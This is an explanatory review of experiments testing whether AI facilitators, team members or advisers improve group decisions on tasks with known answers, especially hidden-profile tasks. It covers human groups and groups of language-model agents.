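# Using tasks with known answers to measure whether AI improves group judgment

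## Why test group judgment on questions with known answers?

Juries, medical teams and hiring committees make decisions together, and people now bring AI into such discussions. The AI is usually a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, which can summarize a conversation, prompt a quiet member or look up a fact. To test whether this help makes groups more accurate, researchers use problems whose correct answers they already know or will soon learn. They add AI to some of the groups and compare the scores.

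A large study whose task had no correct answer shows why a test of group judgment needs one. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) asked groups of three to divide real money, $7,200 in all, among nine charities. Across two experiments, 846 people filled 879 places, with a few taking part twice. Each round presented a group with three of the charities. Members divided the budget alone, discussed it by text for five minutes, then each divided it again. The researchers scored consensus from 0 to 100 by how closely the three allocations matched, and groups that agreed more had more say in where the money went.

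The first experiment only compared AI models with one another. The second, with 675 participants, also had rounds without AI, so only it can show what the AI changed. Discussion raised consensus by an average of 7.1 points without AI, 7.1 points with an AI that stepped in when it detected a problem, such as a silent member, and 8.5 points with an AI that summarized. These differences were not statistically significant, but at least half of the discussions without AI ended at the maximum score of 100, which left little room for improvement.

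Participants nonetheless favoured the rounds with AI when the researchers asked them to compare, although their satisfaction ratings straight after each round averaged 4.5 out of 5 with or without it. The problem-spotting AI also changed how groups divided the money, reducing the Global Fund for Women's share by 5.5 percentage points compared with rounds without AI. Judging from the transcripts, this may have happened partly because the AI tended to restate a split that one member had proposed, which gave an outlying number more weight. There is no correct way to divide money among nine reputable charities, so the experiment could measure whether the AI changed the decision but not whether it improved it.

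*Learning to GUIDE the Group* (Liu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that shares two authors with the charity study, also didn't measure whether groups got anything right. The researchers let an AI work out its own rules for running a discussion and tried it on the charity task, a negotiation and an open conversation. They recorded whether groups agreed, how much members wrote and how they felt, and they used an AI judge whose verdicts they had checked against human raters. Groups reported less friction under the AI's rules than under the researchers' hand-written instructions, which is a worthwhile improvement.

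### Satisfaction, agreement and accuracy

When a question has a known answer, researchers can tell that a group chose wrongly even if its members agreed and thought their discussion was productive. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) had 281 groups of five choose which of three fictional cities should host a sporting event. In 254 of the groups, all the members reported the same decision, and members rated their discussions as productive whether or not they had help. Yet only 21 to 31 percent of groups, depending on the kind of help, chose the best city.

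A group's accuracy can also improve without its members noticing. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) gave 138 groups of three a hiring decision. AI help raised the share of groups that reached the right choice from 32.6 to 56.5 percent, but members' ratings of how well their group had worked stayed the same. The study's measure of accuracy also depends on agreement, because a group counted as right only if all three members voted for the best candidate. Groups with AI were much more likely to vote unanimously for *some* candidate, so part of the gain may come from members agreeing more often rather than from finding the right answer.

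The distinction matters for scalable oversight, the search for methods that let people judge the work of AI systems more capable than themselves. If AI assistance left human judges content and unanimous but wrong, oversight would fail without anyone noticing. Researchers in that field therefore run similar tests in which non-experts act as judges and experts have the answers. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) takes its rules for combining human verdicts from research on group judgment.

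### The basic experiment

Researchers give every group the same problem and randomly assign some groups to use AI. They then score each group's decision against the known correct answer. The estimated effect of the AI is the average score with it minus the average score without it. In the hiring experiment, 26 of 46 groups with a shared AI were right, compared with 15 of 46 groups without AI, a difference of 23.9 percentage points.

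Randomly assigning groups to use AI or work without it makes it possible to estimate the effect of AI on their scores. Groups that choose to use AI may be keener or more skilled than groups that do not, or they may have harder problems, and any of these could produce a difference in scores. With random assignment, any other differences between the two sets of groups are due to chance, and statistical theory gives the size of the difference in scores that chance would produce. With 46 groups in each set, that difference is not small. The 95 percent interval for the success rate ran from 20.9 to 47.0 percent for the unaided groups and from 42.2 to 69.8 percent for the aided groups.

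Members of a group influence one another, so each group counts as one result, and the 414 participants in that experiment supply 138 results. Researchers also have to decide what the other groups get in place of AI (nothing, a written reminder to share information, or a human in the same role), and that choice changes what the comparison means.

### Four kinds of answer key

An experimenter can fix the answer **by construction**, by writing it into the materials. In the city task, Alsobay and colleagues wrote ten facts about each city and counted a favourable fact as +1, an unfavourable one as −1 and a neutral one as 0. One city scored 6 and the others 2 and 0. They then dealt out the facts so that each member's facts alone favoured a different city. Such a task is a *hidden profile*, in which the best option becomes clear only when members combine facts that each holds alone. The weakness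 is that this scoring ignores how much each fact matters to the group. A group that cares more about transport than humidity might sensibly choose the second city and be marked wrong. Córdova and colleagues avoided this by telling participants beforehand that the best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings.

Some answer keys come from experts. In the NASA moon task, a crew has crash-landed on the moon and must rank 15 salvaged items by usefulness. Specialists at NASA's manned spacecraft center set the official order. A group's error is the sum of the distances between its ranks and theirs, from 0 for identical rankings to a maximum of 112. The matches rank last because they can't burn without oxygen. Other placements are more debatable, but errors on them count just as much. The exercise is so common in management training and psychology that a participant, or an AI model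 trained on public text, may have seen the official order before. Expert keys can also list several correct answers. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) used written medical cases. In 34 percent of them, the case's author had listed several correct diagnoses, and a match with any of them counted.

**Later events** provide the answers when groups make forecasts. In *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings* (Schumann, Bader and colleagues, 2026), small groups of baseball fans predicted 34 games on the day of play. Groups picked the winner 76.4 percent of the time with an AI that searched the web for relevant facts, and 60.0 percent of the time without it. The AI made no detectable difference when groups predicted the total number of runs. Nobody can leak or dispute answers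 of this kind, but they depend partly on luck. A group that rightly backs a team with a 60 percent chance of winning will still be scored as wrong four times in ten. Every game had both aided and unaided groups, so neither side faced harder games, but 34 games is still a small sample. If the AI's searches only pushed groups toward favourites, it would look skilled in any three weeks when favourites did well. Another reason to want a repeat is that three of the four authors work for Unanimous AI, the company whose system they tested.

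Some problems are hard to solve well but have answers that can be graded mechanically. In *Task complexity moderates group synergy*, Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues (2021) asked people to assign students to rooms. Each student is worth a certain number of points in each room, and rules forbid certain pairs from sharing a room or living next door to each other. To grade an answer, one adds up the points and checks for broken rules. Researchers still have to choose what to grade, and that choice can change the result. Groups were more efficient than the most efficient individual on complex versions of the task, but not on simple ones. According to the University of Pennsylvania's summary of the work, *Can we predict whether a team of interacting individuals will outperform*, the groups were more efficient because their speed outweighed a fall in the quality of their solutions, so they would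 look considerably less impressive if graded on quality alone.

### Why groups beat their members, and why they fall short

Groups have two advantages over their individual members. They know more, so five people with different facts can together see a pattern that none could see alone. Their errors can also cancel out when their estimates are averaged. Suppose two people estimate a weight that is really 100 kilograms, and they say 90 and 120. Their errors are 10 and 20, or 15 on average, but the mean of their guesses is 105, an error of only 5, because one guessed too low and the other too high. If they had said 110 and 120, their individual errors would have been the same size, but the mean would have been 115, no better than their average error of 15. Errors that different judges make in the same direction are called *correlated errors*. As *Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process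 Diversity* explains, large crowds gain a great deal from averaging when their members judge independently and very little when their errors are heavily correlated. Very small crowds gain less in any case, because a few guesses may all fall on the same side of the truth by chance.

Errors can cancel out without any discussion. In a *nominal group*, members answer separately, and a rule such as an average or a vote combines their answers. *Wisdom of crowds and collective decision-making in a survival situation* (Hamada, Nakayama and Saiki, 2020) compared this method with discussion. In the study, 119 Japanese students ranked the items in the moon task alone, then agreed on a ranking in groups of four or five. Each group's individual lists were also combined by a points system, in which an item earns points for its place on every list and the totals set the order. Both methods produced better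 rankings than the individuals did, but discussion did no better than the points system. So when a group outscores its average member after a discussion, the discussion may explain little of the improvement.

Groups can also fail to use information that their members already have. Córdova and colleagues cite the commission on the September 11 attacks, which found that several agencies each held clues to the plot, but a habit of not sharing kept any of them from piecing it together. In laboratory groups, some people say nothing because they are shy or leave the work to others. In Alsobay and colleagues' unaided groups, every member contributed a new fact in only 39 percent of cases. Those who do speak tend to repeat what everyone already knows and to mention facts that favour their own first choice. Others go along with the apparent majority, and the group decides before it has considered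 the alternatives.

AI could weaken these habits or make them worse. In Carnegie Mellon University's *New Paper Co-authored by Tepper School Researchers*, the researcher Jason Burton warned that language models can overlook minority views and favour the most common opinions, creating "a false sense of agreement".

### What part the AI plays

AI can help a group in several different roles. A *facilitator* steers the discussion without giving its own view of the answer. The AI in the hiring experiment summarized the discussion, prompted quiet members to contribute, and argued for another candidate when the group agreed too quickly. It had access to the candidates' ratings only through what members wrote in the chat, so it could not just give them the answer. A facilitator may not stay neutral in practice, however. The AI in the charity study had instructions not to suggest allocations, but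 allocations still shifted.

An *AI team member* contributes its own facts or recommendations, as did the baseball AI, which wrote 18 percent of the messages in its groups. If such a group improves, the cause may be better discussion or just better information, and a score alone can't distinguish between them.

The AI can instead serve as a private adviser to each person. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases, half of them with a language model. The median score was 76 percent with the model and 74 percent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The physicians worked alone, but a committee whose members each consult a chatbot before the meeting is in a similar position. Whether the AI helps people privately is separate from what kind of help it gives. Córdova and colleagues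 gave some groups one shared facilitator and others a private facilitator for each member. In each condition, 26 of 46 groups succeeded, though participants preferred the shared facilitator.

The AI can also stay out of the conversation and count as one more vote in a nominal group. Zöller and colleagues combined physicians' ranked diagnoses for 2,133 cases with those of five language models, giving more weight to sources that had done well on other cases. The mixed groups beat physicians alone and models alone. Physicians and models erred on different cases. When a model missed the correct diagnosis entirely, an individual physician still listed it 30 to 38 percent of the time.

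That result is an example of *synergy*, which for groups that include AI means scoring higher than both the humans alone and the AI alone. (Psychologists also use the word for all-human groups that beat their average member or their best one.) Synergy is a much stricter test than improvement. In the 2024 trial, the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the unaided doctors, and doctors who could consult it also scored far below it. Both medical studies used models that newer ones have long since surpassed. As AI scores rise, a group can outscore the AI only if its people contribute something the AI lacks.

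## How does a hidden-profile task work, and why do groups fail it?

Suppose three friends are choosing between two flats and agree that every advantage counts equally. Flat A is cheap, quiet and close to a station. Flat B has a balcony and a new kitchen. All three friends know about the balcony and the kitchen, but each knows only one of A's advantages.

| | Knows about A | Knows about B | Prefers |
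|---|---|---|---|
| First friend | cheap | balcony, new kitchen | B, two to one |
| Second friend | quiet | balcony, new kitchen | B, two to one |
| Third friend | near a station | balcony, new kitchen | B, two to one |
| All three together | cheap, quiet, near a station | balcony, new kitchen | A, three to two |

Each friend judges sensibly from the facts they have, but all three choose the worse flat. A nominal group, which votes without discussion, would also choose B unanimously. Giving confident voters more weight wouldn't help either. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* illustrates this with three people judging a suspect. All three know the same two incriminating facts, but each knows only one of the three exonerating facts, a different one for each person, so they all lean toward "guilty". Only sharing facts can reveal the better answer, so the task tests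 the group's discussion.

### The original experiment

*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) introduced the design. Students at Miami University read about three fictional candidates for student body president and then, in groups of four, chose one. Candidate A had eight good points, four neutral and four bad. B and C each had four good points, eight neutral and four bad.

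In some groups, every member read all the facts. In the others, each member read only two of A's eight good points but all four of its bad ones. In some of these groups, the facts each member read favoured B, while in others they favoured B for half the members and C for the other half. Every fact still reached at least one member of each group, and the researchers warned participants that their colleagues might know things they did not.

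Of the 18 fully informed groups, 83 percent chose A, compared with 18 percent of the 38 groups with divided information. Discussion did not correct the error. Where the facts members received favoured B, the share of individuals who preferred B rose from 61 percent before the discussion to 75 percent after it. Stasser and Titus had expected that a split between B and C would make groups examine the candidates more thoroughly, but those groups chose A no more often than the other groups with divided information. Seven groups with divided information did choose A, and each had at least two members who preferred A before the discussion.

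Later experiments repeated the result many times, and Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 hidden-profile studies in a meta-analysis. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* (Sharika, Thaikkandi and Platt, 2024) summarizes the main finding: groups with divided information were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups with full information. *Consilience* (2026) reports that the meta-analysis also found that groups discussed shared information much more than private information.

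Psychologists agree less about why this happens. *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?* (Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues, 2025) summarizes three causes from an influential account, the 2007 Information Asymmetries Model. Groups talk mostly about shared facts, they bargain over the preferences they arrived with, and their members rely on facts that others can confirm. Other researchers add that people discount facts that contradict their first choice, which would happen even in a perfect discussion.

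### Shared facts have more chances to come up

Shared facts can dominate a discussion even if nobody prefers them. Suppose each member mentions any fact they know with probability *p*, independently of the others. If *n* people know a fact, they all stay silent about it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so it comes up with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 0.3, a fact that three people know comes up 66 percent of the time, and a fact that one person knows comes up 30 percent of the time.

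In the flats example, both of the other friends must mention their private facts before the first friend can see that A wins. With *p* at 0.3, that happens 9 percent of the time (0.3 × 0.3). With *p* at 0.8, it happens 64 percent of the time, so getting people to say more of what they know can help a great deal. Adding people who know only the shared facts makes the imbalance worse. In a group of five with *p* at 0.3, a fact that everyone knows comes up 83 percent of the time, while a private one still comes up 30 percent of the time.

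This is half of what Stasser and Titus called the biased sampling model. The other half is that *p* varies with people's preferences. Members remember facts that support their current choice more easily, and they expect one another to argue for what they prefer. In a hidden profile, the private facts that would lead the group to the right answer mostly contradict the preferences of the people who hold them, so *p* is lowest for those facts.

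Stasser and Titus tested the model indirectly, by asking members before and after the discussion to write down what they remembered. Members with divided information remembered more of the winner's good points afterwards, although most had read those points beforehand. They did not remember significantly more of its bad points, which other members could have told them.

Talking about shared facts may do no harm in itself. In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) asked groups of three which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups discussed shared facts more than private ones, but only the amount of private information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

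### People discount facts that contradict their first choice

Failure to share facts is only part of the problem, because people can miss the best option even when they have all the facts. In Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt's 2003 paper, *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, participants read partial information about job candidates, formed a preference, and then read the record of an invented discussion in which every fact came up. Few of those whose partial information had misled them found the best candidate. They also rated facts that supported their first choice as better than facts that opposed it. This may come from checking a fact more carefully when it clashes with what they believe, and so finding more wrong with it, rather than from stubbornness.

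A discussion record still contains traces of a group, such as colleagues confirming one another's facts. In *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles*, Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2010) removed most of these traces. They put the facts about three candidates for a professorship on three plain lists, each favouring the wrong candidate, and varied how students received the lists.

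| Procedure | Found the best candidate |
|---|---|
| Read one list, chose, read the other two, chose again | 25% of 16 individuals |
| Read all three lists, then chose | 78% of 18 individuals |
| Read one complete list, then chose | 87% of 15 individuals |
| Read one list each, chose, then decided in groups of three | 7% of 15 groups |
| Read the complete list, chose, then decided in groups of three | 100% of 5 groups |

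The important comparison is between the first two rows. Both sets of students eventually saw the same three lists, but those who had committed to a choice after one list did far worse. The samples are small, and part of the difference may come from labeling. The students who chose early saw their first list described as their own information, which people tend to trust more.

Individual bias could account for almost all of the groups' failure or for less than half of it, depending on how readily a group gives way to one member who is right. Faulmüller and colleagues imagined groups of three that share every fact perfectly, in which each member has a 25 percent chance of finding the best candidate. If the majority decides, at least two members must be right, which happens in 16 percent of groups. If one correct member always persuades the others, 58 percent of groups succeed (1 − 0.75³). The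 real groups succeeded 7 percent of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from 16 percent but well below 58 percent.

### Confirmation and repetition

Shared facts have another advantage, which psychologists call *social validation*. People judge a fact to be more accurate and relevant when a colleague says "yes, I have that too", which nobody else can say about a private fact.

Faulmüller and colleagues tested whether failure on hidden-profile tasks depends on social validation. Their participants read a discussion record in which the confirmed facts favoured Candidate B and the full set of facts favoured A. Some participants had started with information that favoured C. If confirmation were a stronger influence than their initial preference, they should have moved to B, but only 19 percent did. Another 23 percent chose A, and 58 percent stayed with C. Among participants who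 started with B, which the confirmed facts supported, the share who stayed was also 58 percent. Social validation may still matter in live groups, but people can fail to identify the best candidate without it.

*Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* puts more weight on repetition. Groups mention shared facts repeatedly, and people fail to allow for the repetition. The results from the students who read all three lists at once partly test this idea, because those students saw each shared fact three times. They scored 78 percent, against 87 percent for students who saw each fact once. With 33 students between the two conditions, that difference could be chance, and it is much smaller than the effect of choosing early.

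### Groups settle too early

Members may also treat a discussion as a negotiation, in which they find out who prefers what and settle on the most popular option. In a hidden profile, the best option starts with almost no supporters, so it loses. Stasser and Titus's results fit this account. In 47 of their groups, one candidate started with more supporters than any other, and 43 of those groups chose that candidate. But the same pattern would appear if members listened to every argument and privately stuck to their first choices.

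Experiments on delaying agreement have had mixed results. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups that used devil's advocacy, in which someone argues against the emerging choice, made better decisions than groups that talked freely, but had more personal conflict. The benefit may be smaller when the profile is harder, according to the paper. Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues used a different advocacy procedure in *Information sampling and group decision making*. Their groups discussed more shared and more private facts, but according to Faulmüller and colleagues, the decisions did not improve.

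That last result shows why it is worth separating a failure to share facts from a failure to use them. The general model in *How to achieve synergy in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch, 2012) includes this distinction. A group has to discuss enough information without bias, then process it thoroughly and without bias. A researcher who records only the final decision can't tell which step went wrong. It helps to count the private facts mentioned in the transcript and to include a condition in which everyone receives all the facts after forming a first impression.

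### Strong profiles, weak profiles and the full-information control

Facts can be unevenly distributed without misleading anyone. Stasser and Titus illustrate this with seven facts in favour of A and four in favour of B, divided among three people. Suppose everyone knows B's four facts and four of A's, and each person also holds a different one of A's remaining three. Everyone then sees five facts for A and four for B, so the group can choose A without anyone learning anything new. If everyone instead knows B's four facts but only one of A's, and each person holds a different two of the remaining six, everyone sees three facts for A and four for B. Each person then prefers B, and the group can choose correctly only if discussion changes minds.

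A group may score low on a strong profile because its members didn't pool their facts or because the task is too hard. To help tell these apart, researchers give some participants all the facts from the start. This *full-information control* shows whether people can solve the problem and how high a group might score if its members shared every fact.

A group's result can look different when compared with the control, in which people have all the facts. Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, gave three hidden-profile tasks to 96 people in groups of four. Before discussion, 12.5 percent of answers were right, and after a 15-minute chat 38.5 percent were. People with all the facts were right only 60.4 percent of the time, so discussion delivered a little over half of the available improvement. Even that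 may overstate the groups' success, because the fully informed people had not yet discussed the problem and might have done better if they had. In the 1985 experiment, 67 percent of fully informed individuals preferred A before discussion, and 83 percent of fully informed groups chose A after it.

### Does the best option depend on the experimenter's weights?

If the right answer is set by counting good and bad points, as in the city task, a sensible choice can be marked wrong. Stasser and Titus acknowledged in a footnote that by "best" they meant the option favoured by most of the available information, not the correct one.

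Researchers usually pretest their materials. Stasser and Titus built their candidates from attributes that other people had rated for desirability and importance, and Alsobay and colleagues ran a survey to check that people saw the good, bad and neutral facts about cities as intended. Faulmüller and colleagues chose their facts from 153 statements that 98 people had rated, then showed the complete profiles to 52 students, of whom 87 percent picked the intended candidate. They also pretested the partial lists to check that they misled people, and between 60 and 90 percent chose the wrong candidate, depending on the list.

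Researchers can also state the decision rule. Sharika and colleagues told participants that one candidate was the most suitable and that they should value every attribute equally. In their main analysis, 23 of 44 groups then chose correctly, a much higher rate than in the experiments above. The rule may have helped, but so may the notes that participants could make for the discussion, since Stasser and Titus collected the candidate descriptions before discussion began. A stated rule makes the answer key hard to dispute, but it makes the task less like an ordinary decision, in which people also have to decide what matters.

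Some tasks avoid weights because the facts rule options out. *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* (Stasser and Stewart, 1992) used a murder mystery. Li and colleagues used an evacuation, in which village leaders must choose between a hill, a city across a bridge and a town beyond a tunnel. One leader knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth knows that a fire has blocked the truck. Each fact seems harmless alone, but together they rule out the bridge and the tunnel, which leaves the hill.

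Disagreement over the weights can't explain the drop from 83 to 18 percent in the original experiment. Stasser and Titus assigned students to conditions at random, so students who valued unusual things were about as common in one condition as in another. Such disagreement does undermine the claim that any particular group chose wrongly.

### Groups made up of AI models

The evacuation problem belongs to HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks that Li and colleagues built for groups of language-model agents. Each agent receives the shared facts and its own private ones, exchanges messages with the others, and votes. The researchers wrote three tasks by hand, adapted five from human studies, and selected the other 57 from 200 candidates written by GPT-4.1. They kept a candidate if GPT-4.1 solved it at least 80 percent of the time with all the facts and at most 20 percent of the time with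 only one agent's share.

Across 15 models, agents in groups chose correctly 30.1 percent of the time, while single agents with all the facts did so 80.7 percent of the time. The best performer, Gemini-2.5-Pro, scored 67.1 percent in groups and about 98 percent alone with all the facts. Models that reasoned better on their own did not reliably do better in groups. These results describe an earlier generation of models, all of which newer ones have since overtaken.

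Li and colleagues then looked for the step where the groups failed. On 18 of the tasks, they made every agent state all its facts in its first message. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 3.7 to 92.6 percent, and Gemini-2.5-Flash's rose from 17.3 to 98.2 percent. Adding an agent that only summarized what the others had disclosed helped much less, raising GPT-4.1 to 24.1 percent and Gemini-2.5-Flash to 71.3 percent. The agents could use the facts once they had them, but they did not share them on their own.

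The students in Faulmüller and colleagues' experiment had the opposite problem. Three-quarters of those who chose early still failed when they had every fact. The agents may differ because the prompt for an agent's final vote contains the discussion but not its own earlier vote, so it has no first choice to defend. The students who read all three lists before choosing were in much the same position, and they also did well.

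The agents' failures also show that a group can fail without forgetting anything, since their facts stay in the prompt throughout. The agents have no colleagues to face the next day, but social causes are still possible because models learn from human writing and may have picked up human habits of agreeing. The instructions contributed too, by limiting each message to a sentence or two and not mentioning that other agents might hold different facts. On three tasks, adding that warning raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23.3 to 36.7 percent, and telling agents to share everything raised it to 46.7 percent, still well below the 73.3 percent it reached with full information.

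Larger groups of agents gained less from discussion, which raised accuracy by 34.8 percentage points in groups of three and 0.6 points in groups of seven. The sampling model predicts such a decline even if the agents in larger groups have no additional flaws. The instructions for generating tasks required every private fact to be necessary, so if each has an 80 percent chance of coming up, all of them come up 51 percent of the time with three agents and 21 percent of the time with seven. The evidence on group size is thin, because there were only five tasks for each of the larger sizes. Groups of six also did better than groups of five.

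A simple set of discussion rules required each agent, over two rounds, to share one or two relevant facts and give a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then summarized the evidence and remaining doubts before voting. These rules raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 3.7 to 80.0 percent and Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 17.3 to 72.7 percent, without telling the agents that their information differed. Disagreement alone was much less reliable. On the three-task set, instructing one agent in four to dissent roughly doubled GPT-4.1's accuracy, to 49.2 percent, but cut Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 88.9 to 30.6 percent.

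## Does AI help groups solve hidden-profile tasks?

Three randomized experiments have had very different results. In the largest, an AI facilitator got groups to share more facts, but their decisions did not improve. In another, AI facilitators greatly increased the share of groups that agreed on the right candidate. The third tested AI team members that had facts of their own, which helped a great deal when they had all the facts but made no detectable difference when they had only some.

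| Experiment | What the AI knew at the start | Right without AI | Right with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alsobay and colleagues | No facts about the options | 31% of 70 groups | 23% of 70 groups |
| Córdova and colleagues | The names of the criteria, but no ratings | 33% of 46 groups | 57% of 92 groups |
| Zercher and colleagues | All the facts | 28% of 25 teams | 68% of 28 teams |
| Zercher and colleagues | One person's share of the facts | 28% of 25 teams | 29% of 28 teams |

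Success was harder to achieve in the second experiment, because all three members had to vote for the best candidate.

### More facts, but no better decisions

In the city experiment, Alsobay and colleagues gave 70 groups of five an AI facilitator (GPT-4o) and left another 70 without help. Another 71 groups saw a one-time reminder that people might have different information, and 70 had a sixth participant as facilitator. Every group discussed the cities by text for ten minutes.

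Every 90 seconds, software sent the AI the transcript so far and the time remaining, and the AI wrote a message to the group. Members could also ask it for a message. The AI and the human facilitators had the same instructions, which were to make sure that everyone was heard and shared what they knew, and to keep a tally of pros and cons. Both learned facts about the cities only when members mentioned them.

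Groups with the AI mentioned 2.9 more of the 30 facts than unaided groups, and 2.5 more than groups with a human facilitator. The AI may have drawn out more facts by calling on people. It addressed a particular member in 68 percent of its messages, compared with 25 percent for human facilitators, almost a quarter of whom never addressed anyone directly. Every member contributed a new fact in 61 percent of groups with the AI, compared with 39 percent of unaided groups.

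Yet only 16 of the 70 groups with the AI chose the best city, Eldoron, compared with 22 of the 70 unaided groups. The difference is −8.6 percentage points, with a standard error of √(0.314 × 0.686/70 + 0.229 × 0.771/70), or 7.5 points, and a 95 percent interval from about −23 to +6 points. The AI may therefore have made groups somewhat worse or slightly better at choosing the best city, but a gain like the 24 points in the hiring experiment is very unlikely on this task. Human facilitators did not help either (30 percent of their groups chose Eldoron), nor did the reminder (21 percent).

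One reason is that the extra facts hardly changed which city looked best. Alsobay and colleagues tallied the good and bad facts each group had mentioned to see which city was ahead. Eldoron led in 60 percent of unaided groups and 63 percent of groups with the AI. Groups with the AI spread their attention more evenly over the three cities, but facts about the third city don't help a group choose between Eldoron and Myloria, the city that all five members' fact sheets favoured.

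The larger problem came after members had shared their facts. The shared facts favoured Eldoron in 63 percent of groups with the AI, but only 23 percent chose it. Across all the groups, one more point in Eldoron's favour was associated with about 50 percent higher odds of choosing it over Myloria, while one more point in Myloria's favour was associated with a drop of more than 50 percent. Groups therefore seem to have given more weight to facts about the city they had preferred at the start. This is only a correlation. A group that already preferred Myloria may also have mentioned more of its good points, and the scoring counts every fact equally. Still, the pattern resembles the one in Faulmüller and colleagues' experiment, in which students who had committed to a candidate mostly failed even when they had all the facts. A facilitator that only collects and lists facts does little to change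 how groups weigh them.

Participants rated the AI as better than human facilitators at drawing out and summarizing information, but also as more distracting. Its messages averaged 79 words, compared with nine for the humans, and some people felt rushed or singled out. Distraction alone can't explain why the AI didn't improve decisions, since the human facilitators kept their messages short and didn't improve them either. The human facilitators were ordinary participants given a short set of instructions, so the experiment does not show how a trained facilitator would have done.

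### An AI that decides when to speak

Córdova and colleagues gave groups of three a different problem. Each candidate for a faculty job had ten ratings, and the best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings. All three members saw the same four ratings for each candidate, and each member also saw two that nobody else saw. The table shows how many exceptional ratings each member could see before the discussion.

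| | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Second member | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Third member | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| All three together | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Each member's sheet favoured a different candidate, and the first member's sheet favoured the right one, A. If the first member mentions A's two exceptional private ratings, for mentorship and teaching, the third member can see that A has four exceptional ratings and C has three. The second member also needs to hear about A's rating for collaborations.

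The AI's decision to speak had four steps:

1. Every ten seconds, software checked the chat for new messages from members.
2. If it found one, GPT-5 scored three possible interventions from 0 to 100 according to how helpful each would be at that moment.
3. If the highest score was above 70, GPT-5 wrote a message of that kind, in fewer than 75 words. If not, it stayed silent.
4. If a member posted something while the AI was working, the software discarded the AI's message and began again with the updated chat.

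The first possible intervention was a *summary* of the ratings that members had mentioned. GPT-5 was instructed to score this higher when the group was discussing several things at once or repeating itself. The second was a *nudge* to someone who had not spoken in the last eight to ten lines, or had spoken only in general terms. The third was a *devil's advocate* message, which named the group's current favourite and argued for a rival. Its score rose when members agreed quickly and nobody objected. To avoid repetition, GPT-5 was also instructed to lower an intervention's score if a similar message had appeared recently.

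Suppose all three members agree on Candidate B after a short exchange. GPT-5 might score a summary at 40, a nudge at 30 and a devil's advocate message at 85. Since 85 is above the threshold of 70, it would send the devil's advocate message, pointing out that the group is leaning toward B and arguing for A or C. It would challenge a lean toward A in the same way, because it didn't have the correct answer. The researchers used pilot conversations to help choose the threshold, so that the AI would neither interrupt constantly nor ignore a silent member.

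In groups with a shared facilitator, all members saw these messages. In the other AI condition, each member had a private facilitator, which scored interventions by how much they would help that person. Nearly everyone in both conditions received a summary. Devil's advocate messages reached 76 percent of participants with a shared facilitator and 56 percent of those with private ones. Nudges reached 59 percent and 22 percent, respectively.

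Although the AI did not have the answer, it had two advantages. The instructions for the shared facilitator listed which criteria each member had private information about, so it could tell whom to ask about teaching or funding. Its summaries also counted each candidate's exceptional ratings, which was the rule for finding the best candidate, so a summary could show who was ahead once members had typed in enough of their ratings. A facilitator in a real meeting might know who is responsible for what, but would rarely have such a simple rule to apply.

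Unaided groups mentioned an average of 1.7 of the six private ratings for the best candidate. Groups with a shared AI facilitator mentioned 2.3, and groups with private AI facilitators mentioned 1.9, not significantly more than unaided groups. Both kinds of facilitator raised the success rate by the same amount, so the private ones must have helped in some way other than getting people to share more facts. They may have kept people from dwelling on what everyone knew, because groups with private facilitators repeated public ratings about half as often as unaided groups. That comparison adjusts for how much the groups talked and how many ratings they covered.

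### Better choices or more agreement?

Most of the gain came from more groups reaching agreement. A group could fail by agreeing on the wrong candidate or by not agreeing. Córdova and colleagues report that the odds of a unanimous vote, for any candidate, were 4.11 times as high with private facilitators as without AI, and 4.75 times as high with a shared one. Those ratios and their confidence intervals match 23 unanimous groups without AI, 37 with private facilitators and 38 with a shared one, out of 46 in each condition. (37 unanimous groups and 9 split ones give odds of 37/9, or 4.11, while 23 and 23 give odds of 1.) Combining these counts with the published success rates gives the number of groups that agreed on the right candidate, agreed on a wrong one, or did not agree.

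| Outcome | No AI | Private AI | Shared AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three chose the best candidate | 15 | 26 | 26 |
| All three chose the same wrong candidate | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| Members split | 23 | 9 | 8 |

Unanimous groups were right 65 percent of the time without AI (15 of 23) and 69 percent of the time with it (52 of 75). If AI had made groups agree more often without changing how often unanimous groups were right, the success rate would still have risen from 33 to 53 percent, most of the way to the actual 57 percent. AI also raised the share of groups that were unanimously wrong from 17 to 25 percent, although this could be due to chance.

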